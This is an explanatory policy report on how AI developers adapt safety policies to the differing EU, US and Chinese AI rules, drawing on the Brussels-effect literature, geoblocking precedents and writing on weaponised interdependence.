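# How AI developers set safety policies under rival governance blocs

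## The rules AI developers face and the choices open to them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek usually train one model and offer it in many countries. Those countries disagree about what the model may produce, what its developer must test for and publish, and who may use it. The most important disagreements are among the European Union, the United States and China. Each is a governance bloc, meaning a jurisdiction or group of jurisdictions that sets AI rules with force beyond its borders.

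A developer complies with these rules through its safety policy, which includes all the limits it sets to reduce harm from its models. Most developers have a global default policy that they apply wherever local law does not require something different. When one bloc passes a new law, a developer may change its default for everyone, make an exception for that region, or decide not to operate in that market. The choice depends heavily on which part of the policy the law affects.

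### The layers of a safety policy

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help making a virus more contagious. Several safeguards apply to that request, and the developer controls each in a different way.

In a frontier safety framework, a developer publishes which severe risks it tests its models for, typically including help with biological weapons, and what it will do if a model reaches set thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for the most capable models, found four duties in all of them: write such a framework, assess the model's dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, and publish the framework, with redactions if needed. The framework commits the developer to building safeguards that might stop a user from getting dangerous help, but is not itself a safeguard.

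In safety training, a developer takes a model that can already predict text and trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, until it refuses to help make a dangerous virus but still explains to a student how vaccines work. This changes the model's own parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the same refusals apply wherever the model is used. A developer that wants different refusals in another country has to train a second version or adjust the first one's behavior with controls outside the model.

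Usage rules are the terms customers accept, such as bans on weapons work, fraud and sexual images of real people. A company can quickly rewrite them for one country, but they restrain only users who obey them or whom the company catches. Lawyers also doubt how much these rules protect the developer. According to *The EU AI Act*, a briefing for AI companies by the London law firm Slaughter and May, European guidance suggests that a restriction in the terms may not be enough to keep a company outside EU law.

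Filters are programs separate from the model. One may check the user's message before the model receives it, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. Either can block the exchange about the virus. Because filters don't change the model's parameters, a developer can run one set for traffic from Germany and another for traffic from Brazil.

The last set of rules governs who may have access at all, by age, location, profession or nationality. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only restricted access to its model Mythos after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Governments can also impose such limits. According to CSIS, the US government issued a directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, for anyone who is not a US citizen.

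### The European Union

The EU published its general AI statute, the AI Act, in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans nine practices, listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are legal but subject to strict requirements. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Their providers must document them and summarise the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Commission presumes mainly from the amount of computation used in training, its provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

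These parts start at different times. The dates below come from *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, which updated it in October 2026, after the amendment had postponed the high-risk rules.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models, at first without fines for their providers |
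| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the duty to mark AI-generated content; enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child abuse material; the marking duty for certain systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products |

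The rules that bind chatbot makers today are those on GPAI models, banned practices and marking. The marking duty requires providers of AI systems to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, sound and video that their systems generate. For most formats, the accompanying code of practice calls for both digitally signed metadata, which travels with the file, and a watermark that people cannot perceive. Plain text is harder to mark because a string of characters has nowhere to carry metadata. Developers usually use a statistical watermark instead, slightly shifting which words the model picks to create a pattern that a detector can later find.

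The Act is also extraterritorial, meaning that it binds companies outside the EU. It covers any provider, wherever it is based, that puts an AI system or GPAI model on the EU market. It also covers non-EU providers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU, a test that Slaughter and May find troublesome. As the Act is worded, if a user generates an image in India and shares it on social media in France, the maker of the image generator could fall within its scope. The Commission's guidelines state that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" downstream use should not be enough alone, but they do not explain how a company would prove that a use was any of those things.

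### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The Trump administration has favoured light regulation since it took office in January 2025, though it grew more concerned about the strongest models after Mythos. In June 2026 it set up a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government access to models before release. The federal testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Export controls, which restrict sending goods, software or services to named countries or users, have the longest reach of the federal rules. The June directive on Mythos and Fable was an export control.

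Binding duties on developers come mostly from the states. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework, and Illinois has since approved a similar law. Other state laws address particular harms. Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned "nudification", the use of AI to make a person in a photograph appear undressed, with penalties of $500,000 per violation.

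The main dispute in American AI policy is whether state AI laws will survive pre-emption, the power of federal law to displace state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and created a Justice Department task force. The task force's only job is "to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with the administration's policy, as quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. In a March 2026 framework, the White House argued that states should not regulate the development of models because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework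 to preempt states* reports.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can override one, and so far neither has done much to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a more modest attempt in the House that June, by a Republican and a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override state AI laws but also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Pre-emption need not mean weaker rules, since it could replace many state duties with one federal duty that is harder to meet.

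In the courts, the administration has sided with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026), and in August it supported the company's challenge to Minnesota's nudify ban (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). In September a federal judge refused to suspend the Minnesota ban. Judging by the case summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the reasons were largely procedural, as xAI had waited three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed, and its argument that the ban violates freedom of speech remains undecided.

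The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats both houses of Congress from January 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concludes that the result upends Republican plans to pre-empt state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks a federal standard has become possible. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), predicts a sharp rise in legislation at both levels, along with hearings on how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Developers planning for the American market now have to obey state laws and allow for the chance that Congress will replace them.

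### China

China has no single AI statute. Its regulators, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, write narrow rules for one technology at a time. The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which seven government departments issued jointly in 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only in-house or offers only to customers abroad. Covered providers must, among other things, keep content that the state forbids out of their models' answers.

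The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* traces the later rules built on this base up to early 2026. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry two labels, one that people can see or hear and one hidden in the file. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into national legislation for the first time and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. Providers also have to file their algorithms with the authorities, and local regulators have acted against AI services that had not done so.

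The Measures thus apply according to whether a developer serves the mainland public, while the EU's second test depends on where a system's output ends up. A developer knows whether it serves the Chinese public but may not know whether an image from its system has reached the EU.

### Three ways in which rules differ

Differing rules are often compatible because one is stricter, and a company that meets the stricter rule satisfies both. For example, the EU's ninth ban covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Minnesota's law appears broader because, according to AI Challenge Watch's summary, it depends on whether the new image contains a realistic "intimate part" that the original did not. A company whose image generator refuses every such edit complies with both laws, and it can apply that policy worldwide because no government requires companies to offer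 the service.

Other rules cover different matters, so a developer must meet all of them. Both the EU and China require labels on AI-generated content, and several US states have proposed the same, but the second part of the University of Turku overview finds that scope and execution vary a great deal. The European code asks for a hidden watermark, while China requires a notice that viewers can see, so the developer has to build both. Nothing prevents this, but it takes engineering time and may annoy some users.

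Rules are contradictory when no single worldwide policy can satisfy them all. The clearest cases involve political content. China's Interim Measures prohibit content that the state regards as subversive, while an American executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that answer truthfully and without ideological slant. No single answer about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square will meet both requirements. The conflict is limited, however, because the American order applies only to what federal agencies buy.

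Some alleged contradictions depend on a disputed reading of the law. The executive order of December 2025 objected that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes between protected groups. If that is right, a developer cannot obey the law and keep its model accurate. But if the developer can comply by finding and correcting errors that harm one group, the law adds a duty without creating a contradiction. The claims in the order and the lawsuit do not settle what compliance requires in practice.

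### Four responses

A developer that faces a new rule in one bloc can apply it everywhere. Anthropic did so with the EU's marking duty in 2026, when it announced a watermark for the text its models generate. It built the watermark into the model for users worldwide and explicitly tied the decision to the AI Act. Slaughter and May consider this perhaps the most significant sign so far that the Act shapes what providers do outside Europe. They also suggest that Anthropic may have mainly wanted to avoid serving different models to different regions, which takes a great deal of computing power because each version needs its own chips. Users outside the EU therefore get the watermark even though their own laws did not require it. The watermark affects which words the model picks, and although Anthropic says that people cannot notice the difference, the announcement angered many users.

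The second option is a regional version, a model or product whose safeguards, content rules or features differ by market. Its cost depends on which part of the system has to differ. Adding a visible label for users in mainland China only requires changing the interface, and a local filter is not much harder. A difference in the model's parameters, or in how its words are selected, requires running separate models side by side. Regional versions are also the obvious way to comply with contradictory rules, as long as the developer can tell where its users are and each government accepts control over only its own territory.

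A developer can also launch a product in a region without the feature that causes the legal trouble, or add that feature months later. The usual tool is geoblocking, which switches a feature off for users in a given place. Slaughter and May expect developers to withhold some features and some whole products in Europe, partly because the reach of the AI Act is so uncertain. A company may hold back a feature it doesn't believe is illegal because nobody can tell it what would make the feature safe to launch.

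Finally, a developer can leave a market or never enter it. China's Interim Measures place no obligations on a company that offers nothing to the mainland public, but the EU's AI Act may still apply to a developer outside the EU market if its output reaches the EU. Sometimes a developer's own government makes this decision for it by closing the market, as the directive on Mythos and Fable did with foreign users.

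Not every developer has all four options. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, it no longer controls filters or access. It can still write a framework, train the model to refuse certain requests and attach a licence, but it cannot later switch the model off in one country, and users can train away the refusals.

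## The view that the strictest large market sets the default

An influential theory predicts that when a large market adopts a strict rule, companies that want to keep selling there will often apply the rule everywhere, because making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two. Scholars developed the theory to explain rules on cars, chemicals and privacy, and only later applied it to AI.

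### From California to Brussels

David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term "California effect" for this pattern and gave it a chapter in *Trading up* (Vogel, 1995), a study of consumer and environmental regulation in the global economy. The prime example is car emissions. A radio interview with Vogel (Ma and Woods, 2022) describes how, in the 1970s, when Los Angeles had severe air pollution and Congress was passing the Clean Air Act, California sought an exemption that would let it set stricter emission standards than the national ones. A carmaker that wanted Californian customers had to meet those standards, and if it built all its cars to one design, drivers in other states got the cleaner engine too.

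The idea contradicted a common fear that free trade would lead governments to weaken their rules one after another to attract business. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, found evidence for the idea in developing countries that export cars and car parts to countries with stricter emission standards. Their evidence concerns the standards that governments adopt, so it does not show whether a company sells the same design everywhere, which is the choice an AI developer faces.

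Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended the idea from one American state to the EU. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU can make its rules global without treaties or other governments' cooperation, and developed the argument in a 2020 book of the same name. She uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for cases where companies apply EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it. A de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws, may follow if those companies lobby their home governments to hold competitors to the same rules.

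The theory's boldest claim is that companies can settle on one standard even when governments disagree, and that under the right conditions they choose the stricter one. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014), a shorter version of the 2012 article, makes this claim in reply to the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who had argued that rival standards emerge when great powers want different rules.

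### Bradford's five conditions

The first condition is a large market. A company will adapt its product only if the sales it would otherwise lose are worth more than the cost of adapting. The EU had about 500 million consumers when Bradford wrote, many of them wealthy, and Bradford said in Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World* that few companies can afford to abandon them. The pressure on each company depends on its own sales there. An EU directive on recycling cars and limiting the toxic metals in them had almost no effect on American carmakers, who sold virtually no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean carmakers, who sold many there, adapted. An AI developer with few European customers would likewise have little reason to follow the AI Act anywhere.

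A government must also be able to write workable rules and enforce them. *Even Giants* (2022) calls this regulatory capacity and describes a large market as latent power that a government cannot use without that capacity. Bradford stresses the ability to punish companies, which adapt if they would otherwise be excluded from the market or face some other heavy penalty. The EU has that ability in competition policy but much less of it in corporate taxation, where the member states have kept control.

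The government also has to want strict rules. Until the 1980s the United States often set the world's toughest consumer and environmental standards, and European companies adjusted to them. The EU has since taken over that role. It follows the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act on reasonable grounds for concern before they can measure a risk, while American agencies generally have to quantify the risk and show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs. In a critical review of Bradford's book, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objects that European policymakers often don't add up the costs of their rules in advance. This is a reason to doubt that the strictest rule is the best one, a question Bradford deliberately leaves aside in her article, but it doesn't show that companies will fail to follow the rule.

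Strict rules also work better on customers who cannot move away, whom Bradford calls inelastic targets. A bank can avoid a European tax on financial transactions by trading in another city, but a company cannot move Europe's shoppers to a country with looser rules. This helps explain why strict American financial rules have spread less reliably than European product rules. Scholars still dispute whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a strict American corporate governance law, raised standards worldwide or drove foreign companies off American stock exchanges. AI rules apply to both kinds of target. Most chatbot users in France will stay there, but a laboratory that finds European research rules too burdensome can train its models elsewhere.

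These four conditions only get a company to comply inside the EU. The rule spreads further when the company finds it impossible or too expensive to split its product by market, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. The reason is often economic. After the EU adopted REACH, its main chemicals law, Dow announced that all its production would comply, and Estée Lauder came to use a single safety standard for 95% of its production. In other cases, splitting is legally impossible. The EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell after American authorities had cleared it, and two companies cannot merge in one country while staying separate in another. The obstacle can also be technical. According to Bradford, Google changed its practices worldwide because it had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe. Jens Frankenreiter later tested this kind of claim on American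 websites.

Many products and policies are easy to vary by region. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes so that they could set different prices and release dates, and a multinational employer can offer longer holidays in Europe than elsewhere. Even carmakers, the classic example of the California effect, now use different technologies to meet different emission standards. Bradford expects some technical obstacles to separating markets to disappear, because a company that has to apply a costly rule worldwide has a reason to invent a way around them. Regional filters already let AI developers partly separate their markets.

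A company that cannot sell different versions of its product in different markets may have to satisfy several strict governments at once. If one is strict about privacy and another about safety testing, Bradford expects the company to follow the stricter rule on each. Its product could then be more restricted than any single government requires.

### A forecast for AI

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this reasoning to the AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Siegmann was an economics researcher at Oxford, and Anderljung headed policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They published three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and worked from the European Commission's draft of April 2021, so their conclusions are forecasts about a law that changed before it passed.

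They kept the outline of Bradford's conditions and added several points. Besides being large, a market has to contain companies that operate in many countries. EU chemical rules spread because the chemical industry is global, while EU rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell within one region. A rule also spreads more easily when a few companies dominate, since they can all adopt it without losing business to a rival. Google and Facebook, for instance, applied an EU code of conduct on hate speech worldwide. Moving first also helps, because other governments can then write rules that fit the EU's. Finally, customers outside the EU matter as much as those inside it, because if they reject the compliant product, the company will make them a different one.

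On most of these points, Siegmann and Anderljung judged the AI industry favorable to a Brussels effect. They estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, and multinational companies dominate the industry. But the strictest requirements in the draft covered only high-risk systems, which the Commission estimated at 5–15% of the EU market. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that those requirements would directly cover only about 1 or 2% of the world market. Governments also buy many high-risk systems for policing, border control or the courts, and they tend to prefer local suppliers.

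Much of the forecast depends on whether a developer would have to split its product into regional versions early in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking. The earlier the split would have to come, the more likely the developer is to sell the European version everywhere. To build an AI system, a developer collects data, trains a model, adjusts it for particular uses, tests it and adds an interface. If a rule requires a change near the start, such as more representative training data, a developer that wants a laxer version for other markets has to repeat the later stages too. If the rule affects only the interface, the developer can split the product late, with little repeated work. Tesla did this in Europe, where it used a software update to cut back its Autopilot driver-assistance system and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

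Their main forecasts combine that cost with how international each market is:

| Product or rule | Expected to spread beyond the EU? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Likely | Makers usually sell one design worldwide, and repeating the safety studies is expensive |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Changes to data or training are costly to duplicate |
| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausible, but uncertain | Global platforms favor one system, though employers may want models tuned to their region |
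| Legal software and biometric identification | Possible | Customers may take EU compliance as a sign of quality |
| Credit scoring and government uses | Unlikely | Markets are mostly national or regional |
| Notices that users are talking to an AI | Weakly | A company can show the notice only in Europe |
| Bans | Mostly unlikely | A company can withdraw the product from the EU and sell it elsewhere |

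They thought the duties for high-risk systems most likely to spread were documentation, risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company pays for much of this work once, and if it finds a security flaw while testing its European product, it will probably fix the same flaw elsewhere. Human oversight costs more to extend, because a company may need more staff for each additional market. The rules on data could lead a developer to build either one version or two. Following them only in Europe would mean splitting the product early in development, which favors a single version. But if regulators read the rules as requiring European training data, the developer would need a separate European model anyway.

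Nobody can yet check the forecasts about high-risk systems because the duties for those systems have not started. The forecast about notices was based on the draft Act, which would have required companies only to inform users, and the final Act added the marking duty. Anthropic's worldwide watermark fits the logic of early forking because the watermark is part of the model.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's two rivals to have less influence. A "Washington effect" would require American rules stricter than Europe's, and they saw little sign of those. Federal guidance from 2020 had told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach to AI. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a California effect was possible, in which state AI laws influence federal ones, and the states have moved ahead of Congress.

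China was a harder case because it regulates strictly and had rules on recommendation algorithms before the EU passed the AI Act. But many global companies already sell separate products in China, so a new Chinese rule changes only the Chinese version. Those companies would also risk their reputations by extending Chinese censorship to users elsewhere. Chinese rules could still spread through exports, in a "Beijing effect", if Chinese companies followed their home rules in products sold abroad. In 2022, however, the largest Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad or sold different products there. This part of the forecast now looks weaker, since DeepSeek offers its models in many countries.

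Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the theory carries over from privacy to AI. Privacy law dealt with a familiar problem, whereas regulators remain unsure what harm AI will do and which rules would prevent it. Much of the AI Act therefore sets out procedures and leaves the details for later. Crum also questions the assumption that a few large companies will dominate AI as they dominate internet platforms. On this view, regulators will watch one another and copy what works, with the EU as one influence among several. In August 2025, Crum thought it was too early to measure the Act's global effect, so the paper offers a rival forecast and does not refute the theory.

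### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung reduce the company's decision to a comparison of profits. A company that has decided to stay in the EU will pay to develop a compliant version whatever it does elsewhere, so that expense does not affect the choice. Selling the strict version in the rest of the world may put off some customers and add running costs, such as extra staff for human oversight. Selling a laxer version there avoids those losses, but the company then has to build, document and maintain a second product and work out which customers should get it. The company keeps one version when:

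*profit lost by applying the strict rule elsewhere < cost of a second version*

In an invented example, a developer could earn a profit of 80 outside the EU with a laxer version of its model, before paying 3 to build and maintain that version. If applying the EU rule everywhere would cut that profit by 2%, the developer would lose 1.6, which is less than 3, so it would sell one version worldwide. If the rule would cut the profit by 5%, the developer would lose 4 and be better off with two versions. The break-even point is a cut of 3.75%.

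Suppose another state penalizes companies for following EU rules on its territory, and the penalty costs the developer 2. In the case of the 2% loss, applying the EU rule everywhere now costs 3.6 instead of 1.6, so the developer switches to two versions even though the EU rule is no stricter or harder to meet. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of government contracts worth the same amount. Crum describes strong American opposition to the EU's digital rules, but the pressure in that account falls on the European Commission. Such pressure can weaken the rule itself, while a penalty on companies would change their choice even if the rule stayed the same.

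The size of the business outside the EU also matters. If the developer's profit there were 400 and a second version still cost 3, a 1% loss would be 4, so offering two versions would be more profitable. This is why Siegmann and Anderljung expect a stronger Brussels effect where the EU accounts for a larger share of the market. For AI models, however, the cost of a second version may rise as the business grows, because part of it is computing power.

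### What the calculation leaves out

Customers may prefer the stricter product, although the example treats the effect on them as a known loss. Buyers often cannot judge how safe an AI system is, so compliance with a demanding law may reassure them. Siegmann and Anderljung note that buyers in Australia and New Zealand see the EU's CE mark, which shows that a product meets European safety rules, as a sign of quality. If the same happened with AI, applying the rule everywhere would raise profits, and the developer would keep one version even if a second one cost little. But if the strict version is slower or lacks features, customers who can choose a competitor's unrestricted model may leave in greater numbers than the developer expected.

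Reputation can make selling two versions more expensive. Consumer groups have criticized Nestlé for following lower standards in some developing countries than in Europe, and an AI company that offers weaker safeguards outside the EU could face the same complaint from the press or its own staff. Suppose the developer in the example would lose 2 from this criticism, bringing the total cost of two versions to 5. Selling one version would then be better even with a 5% loss of profit, which comes to 4. Reputation can also change a company's behavior without EU regulation. In 2020, before the Commission had published its draft of the AI Act, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM all said they would not sell facial recognition to American police departments.

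Companies also have to guess how strictly a government will enforce its rules. The draft Act allowed fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people to enforce it. Enforcement of the EU's privacy law had been mixed when Siegmann and Anderljung wrote. Regulators had issued 990 fines and penalties by the end of 2021, but a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. A company that expects no enforcement may ignore a rule even inside the EU, in which case the rule does not spread to other markets. Strict enforcement can make offering a second, laxer version less attractive, because a company that fears a large fine for serving it to a European by mistake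 has to spend more on identifying its users.

When a rule might change, developers have reason to choose solutions they can reverse. Crum reports that the Commission considered pausing the AI Act in 2025. A developer that expects a rule to change may prefer a local filter to retraining its global model because it can switch the filter off later, even though the filter might cost more while the rule lasts.

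The inequality also assumes that a product that meets EU law is legal everywhere else. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that this is a simplification and say that incompatible rules would undermine a Brussels effect. If two markets' rules contradict each other, neither set is stricter, so the developer has to build two versions or leave a market, whatever the cost.

Building a second version also makes further versions cheaper. Siegmann and Anderljung expect companies that already sell different products in different markets to keep doing so under a new rule. If the developer in the invented example had already built systems for identifying users and maintaining regional models, a further version might cost 1 instead of 3. The 2% loss of profit, 1.6, would then exceed the cost of a separate version, so the developer would apply the EU rule only in the EU.

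## The views that rules stay local or split by bloc

For one bloc's rule to become a global default, companies must find it expensive to vary their product by country, and other governments must let them follow a foreign standard within their borders. Critics doubt each condition. Goldsmith and Wu (2006), in *Who Controls the Internet*, argued that online companies can treat users differently by location, so each country's law mostly governs the people in it. Some international relations scholars doubt that rival governments will tolerate a shared standard, because a few of those governments control technology that companies everywhere need.

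### Local rules for local users

Goldsmith and Wu, American law professors, wrote against the belief, popular in the 1990s, that the internet would escape national law. Their lead example is a French case from 2000. French law forbids offering Nazi goods for sale, but people in France could open Yahoo's auctions of them. Yahoo argued that it could not tell where its visitors were, so it could obey only by removing the auctions worldwide. The court ordered it to block visitors in France anyway. According to *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, Gannon's review of the book, the court did so only after the plaintiffs showed that new software could work out a visitor's location.

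Critics of the ruling feared that every website would have to follow the most restrictive law anywhere. In the Financial Times article *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, Goldsmith replied that a company could hide the auctions in France and leave them up elsewhere. The order penalized Yahoo only for content it could have kept out with its best efforts. Most websites could ignore France, because a country can enforce its rules only against companies with assets on its territory. A company that finds those rules oppressive can change what it does there or leave, as multinational companies have always done.

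An AI developer that followed this reasoning would obey French rules for users in France and Indian rules for users in India. Elsewhere it would follow the law of its home country and its own preferences. A strict new European law would change the safety policy for users in Europe but not the global default.

The forecast depends on knowing where users are. Early location services sent test messages to a visitor's computer, noted which machines relayed them and compared the route with a database. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007), another review, cites the book's figure that the best services identified the right country 99% of the time, although a determined user could fool them. Goldsmith and Wu did not think such evasion mattered much, because a control that stops most people can achieve most of what a government wants.

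Governments can also pressure the companies that a website depends on, such as internet providers, search engines and credit card firms. In 1999 a business on Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea, offered to host companies that wanted to escape regulation. The business failed partly because nobody would cooperate with companies based there.

Users' preferences, as well as law, create borders online. *Why Geography Matters*, a chapter of the book, traces the first ones to users who wanted different things in different places. Companies that adapted their services for commercial reasons could then use the same tools to obey local law, which lowers the cost of a second version.

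Later practice has mostly gone the way the book predicted. In the early 2020s, Goldsmith and a co-author described location checks as routine in a draft article serialized on The Volokh Conspiracy as *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Geographical Identification, and Blocking Technology*. Netflix showed *Star Trek: Discovery* in Britain but not in the United States because of its licence. Gambling sites admitted only users from places where the sites were licensed. When a court ordered Google to remove a search result, Google usually removed it only for users in that court's jurisdiction. Some users hid their location with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country, and companies kept developing ways to detect this.

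Courts have come to accept imperfect blocking too. The EU's Court of Justice considered a scholarly edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts that was free of copyright in Belgium but not in the Netherlands, where its publishers blocked access. Trimble (2026), in *CJEU Judgment on Geoblocking & Standards for Knowledge of Foreign Copyright Laws*, explains that under the ruling a publisher does not infringe Dutch copyright if its block is "state of the art", even if a reader in Amsterdam can get round it with a VPN. The court left the national court to decide whether this block was good enough. Trimble doubts that a block relying only on IP addresses would be, since newer tools combine several sources of location data. The ruling concerns copyright, so it does not settle whether an AI developer that blocks European users would satisfy the AI Act when someone elsewhere sends the model's output to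 Europe.

### Why a company might still apply one rule everywhere

The local view assumes that a company can cheaply change what users in one place receive without changing it for everyone else. The Yahoo case itself counts against this assumption, because Yahoo took the auctions down for everyone rather than only blocking French visitors, even though Americans could legally buy the goods. Movius (2007) points out that Yahoo complied with the strictest law by doing so.

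Yahoo's reasons are open to dispute. Kerr mentions that blocking only French users was difficult and that France might have seized Yahoo's assets, while Gannon credits the company with good sense. Location software was new at the time, so a company facing the same order today might decide differently. But even with perfect software, Yahoo might have thought these auctions too small and embarrassing to justify a separate policy.

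The book, published six years before Bradford named the Brussels effect, also contains an exception to its own argument. Its abstract says it describes how the EU "sets privacy standards on the Net for the entire world". The two theories therefore differ on how often strict rules spread, and for which products.

A local filter cannot satisfy rules on how AI is trained, a difficulty that auctions did not have. Kerr adds that the success of an online law depends partly on how much compliance it needs. A copyright owner loses little if a few Dutch readers use a VPN, but a government trying to keep everyone from getting help with a biological weapon cannot accept the same rate of evasion. Local filters therefore suit rules on political speech or copyright better than rules on the gravest risks.

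Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that large companies can afford a compliance team for each jurisdiction, while mid-sized ones must either operate in fewer countries or accept legal risk. The post gives no cost figures, but if it is right, OpenAI or Google is more likely than a startup to maintain different settings for different jurisdictions.

### Power over chips, payments and networks

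Governments put pressure on Sealand's customers through nearby companies, and *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how a few governments can do the same to companies on the other side of the world. Global networks for payments, data and manufacturing tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by connecting where others already are. Once a hub exists, no single company can easily leave it. The hubs are mostly in rich countries, above all the United States, and those countries' governments can use them against others. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

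A government can use a hub to collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies that might have no American presence. Those companies had to take the threat seriously because of America's importance to the global financial network.

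A government that controls a hub can punish any company that needs the hub, wherever that company sells. The market power behind the Brussels effect, by contrast, depends on a company's sales in the regulator's own market.

Besides controlling a hub, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run it. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States, acting with its allies, could both monitor the international bank messaging system and cut countries off from it. On the internet, they judged, it could collect information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. The June 2026 directive that closed two Anthropic models to foreigners suggests that the United States now has a tool for cutting other countries off from AI models.

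AI developers need advanced chips and large cloud data centers, so a government that controls either can influence a developer that it does not regulate directly. *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (Huq, 2025) recounts an example of such pressure on a chipmaker from Farrell and Newman's 2023 book, *Underground Empire*. In 2021 the US Commerce Department pressed the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to hand over information about its customers, some of them in China. TSMC had little choice, because it depended on American intellectual property, suppliers and buyers.

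### Three digital empires, or two

Bradford moved partway toward this view in *Digital Empires* (2023). As Huq summarizes the book, the United States favors markets and free speech, China favors state control and technological strength, and the EU favors individual rights. Governments fight "vertical" battles with foreign companies, as when Congress in 2024 ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. They also fight "horizontal" battles with each other, such as those over chip exports.

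Bradford expects democracies to move toward the European model while China's model keeps its appeal elsewhere. She expects the two camps to remain in conflict but not to separate completely, because their economies depend on each other. She retains the idea of the Brussels effect and names AI as a possible next case, but mostly confines the effect to democracies.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts the European half of this forecast. If democracies regulate more because they have lost faith in the American approach, they have no particular reason to copy European law and could write their own. International tension may also lead them to regulate less, since a government that sees its technology companies as national assets will hesitate to restrain them. The division into three also leaves out most of the world. The African Union, for example, has a convention on cybersecurity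 and personal data that differs from EU law on many points.

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that China is promoting its approach to AI governance through the United Nations and a series of initiatives aimed largely at developing countries. They say that if those countries adopt Chinese standards, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell there, while American companies will face higher costs and political dilemmas. Cheap open-weight Chinese models could entrench the standards further. Wong and Fedasiuk urge Washington to compete, but concede that the outcome is still open and that China's diplomacy may so far be more show than substance.

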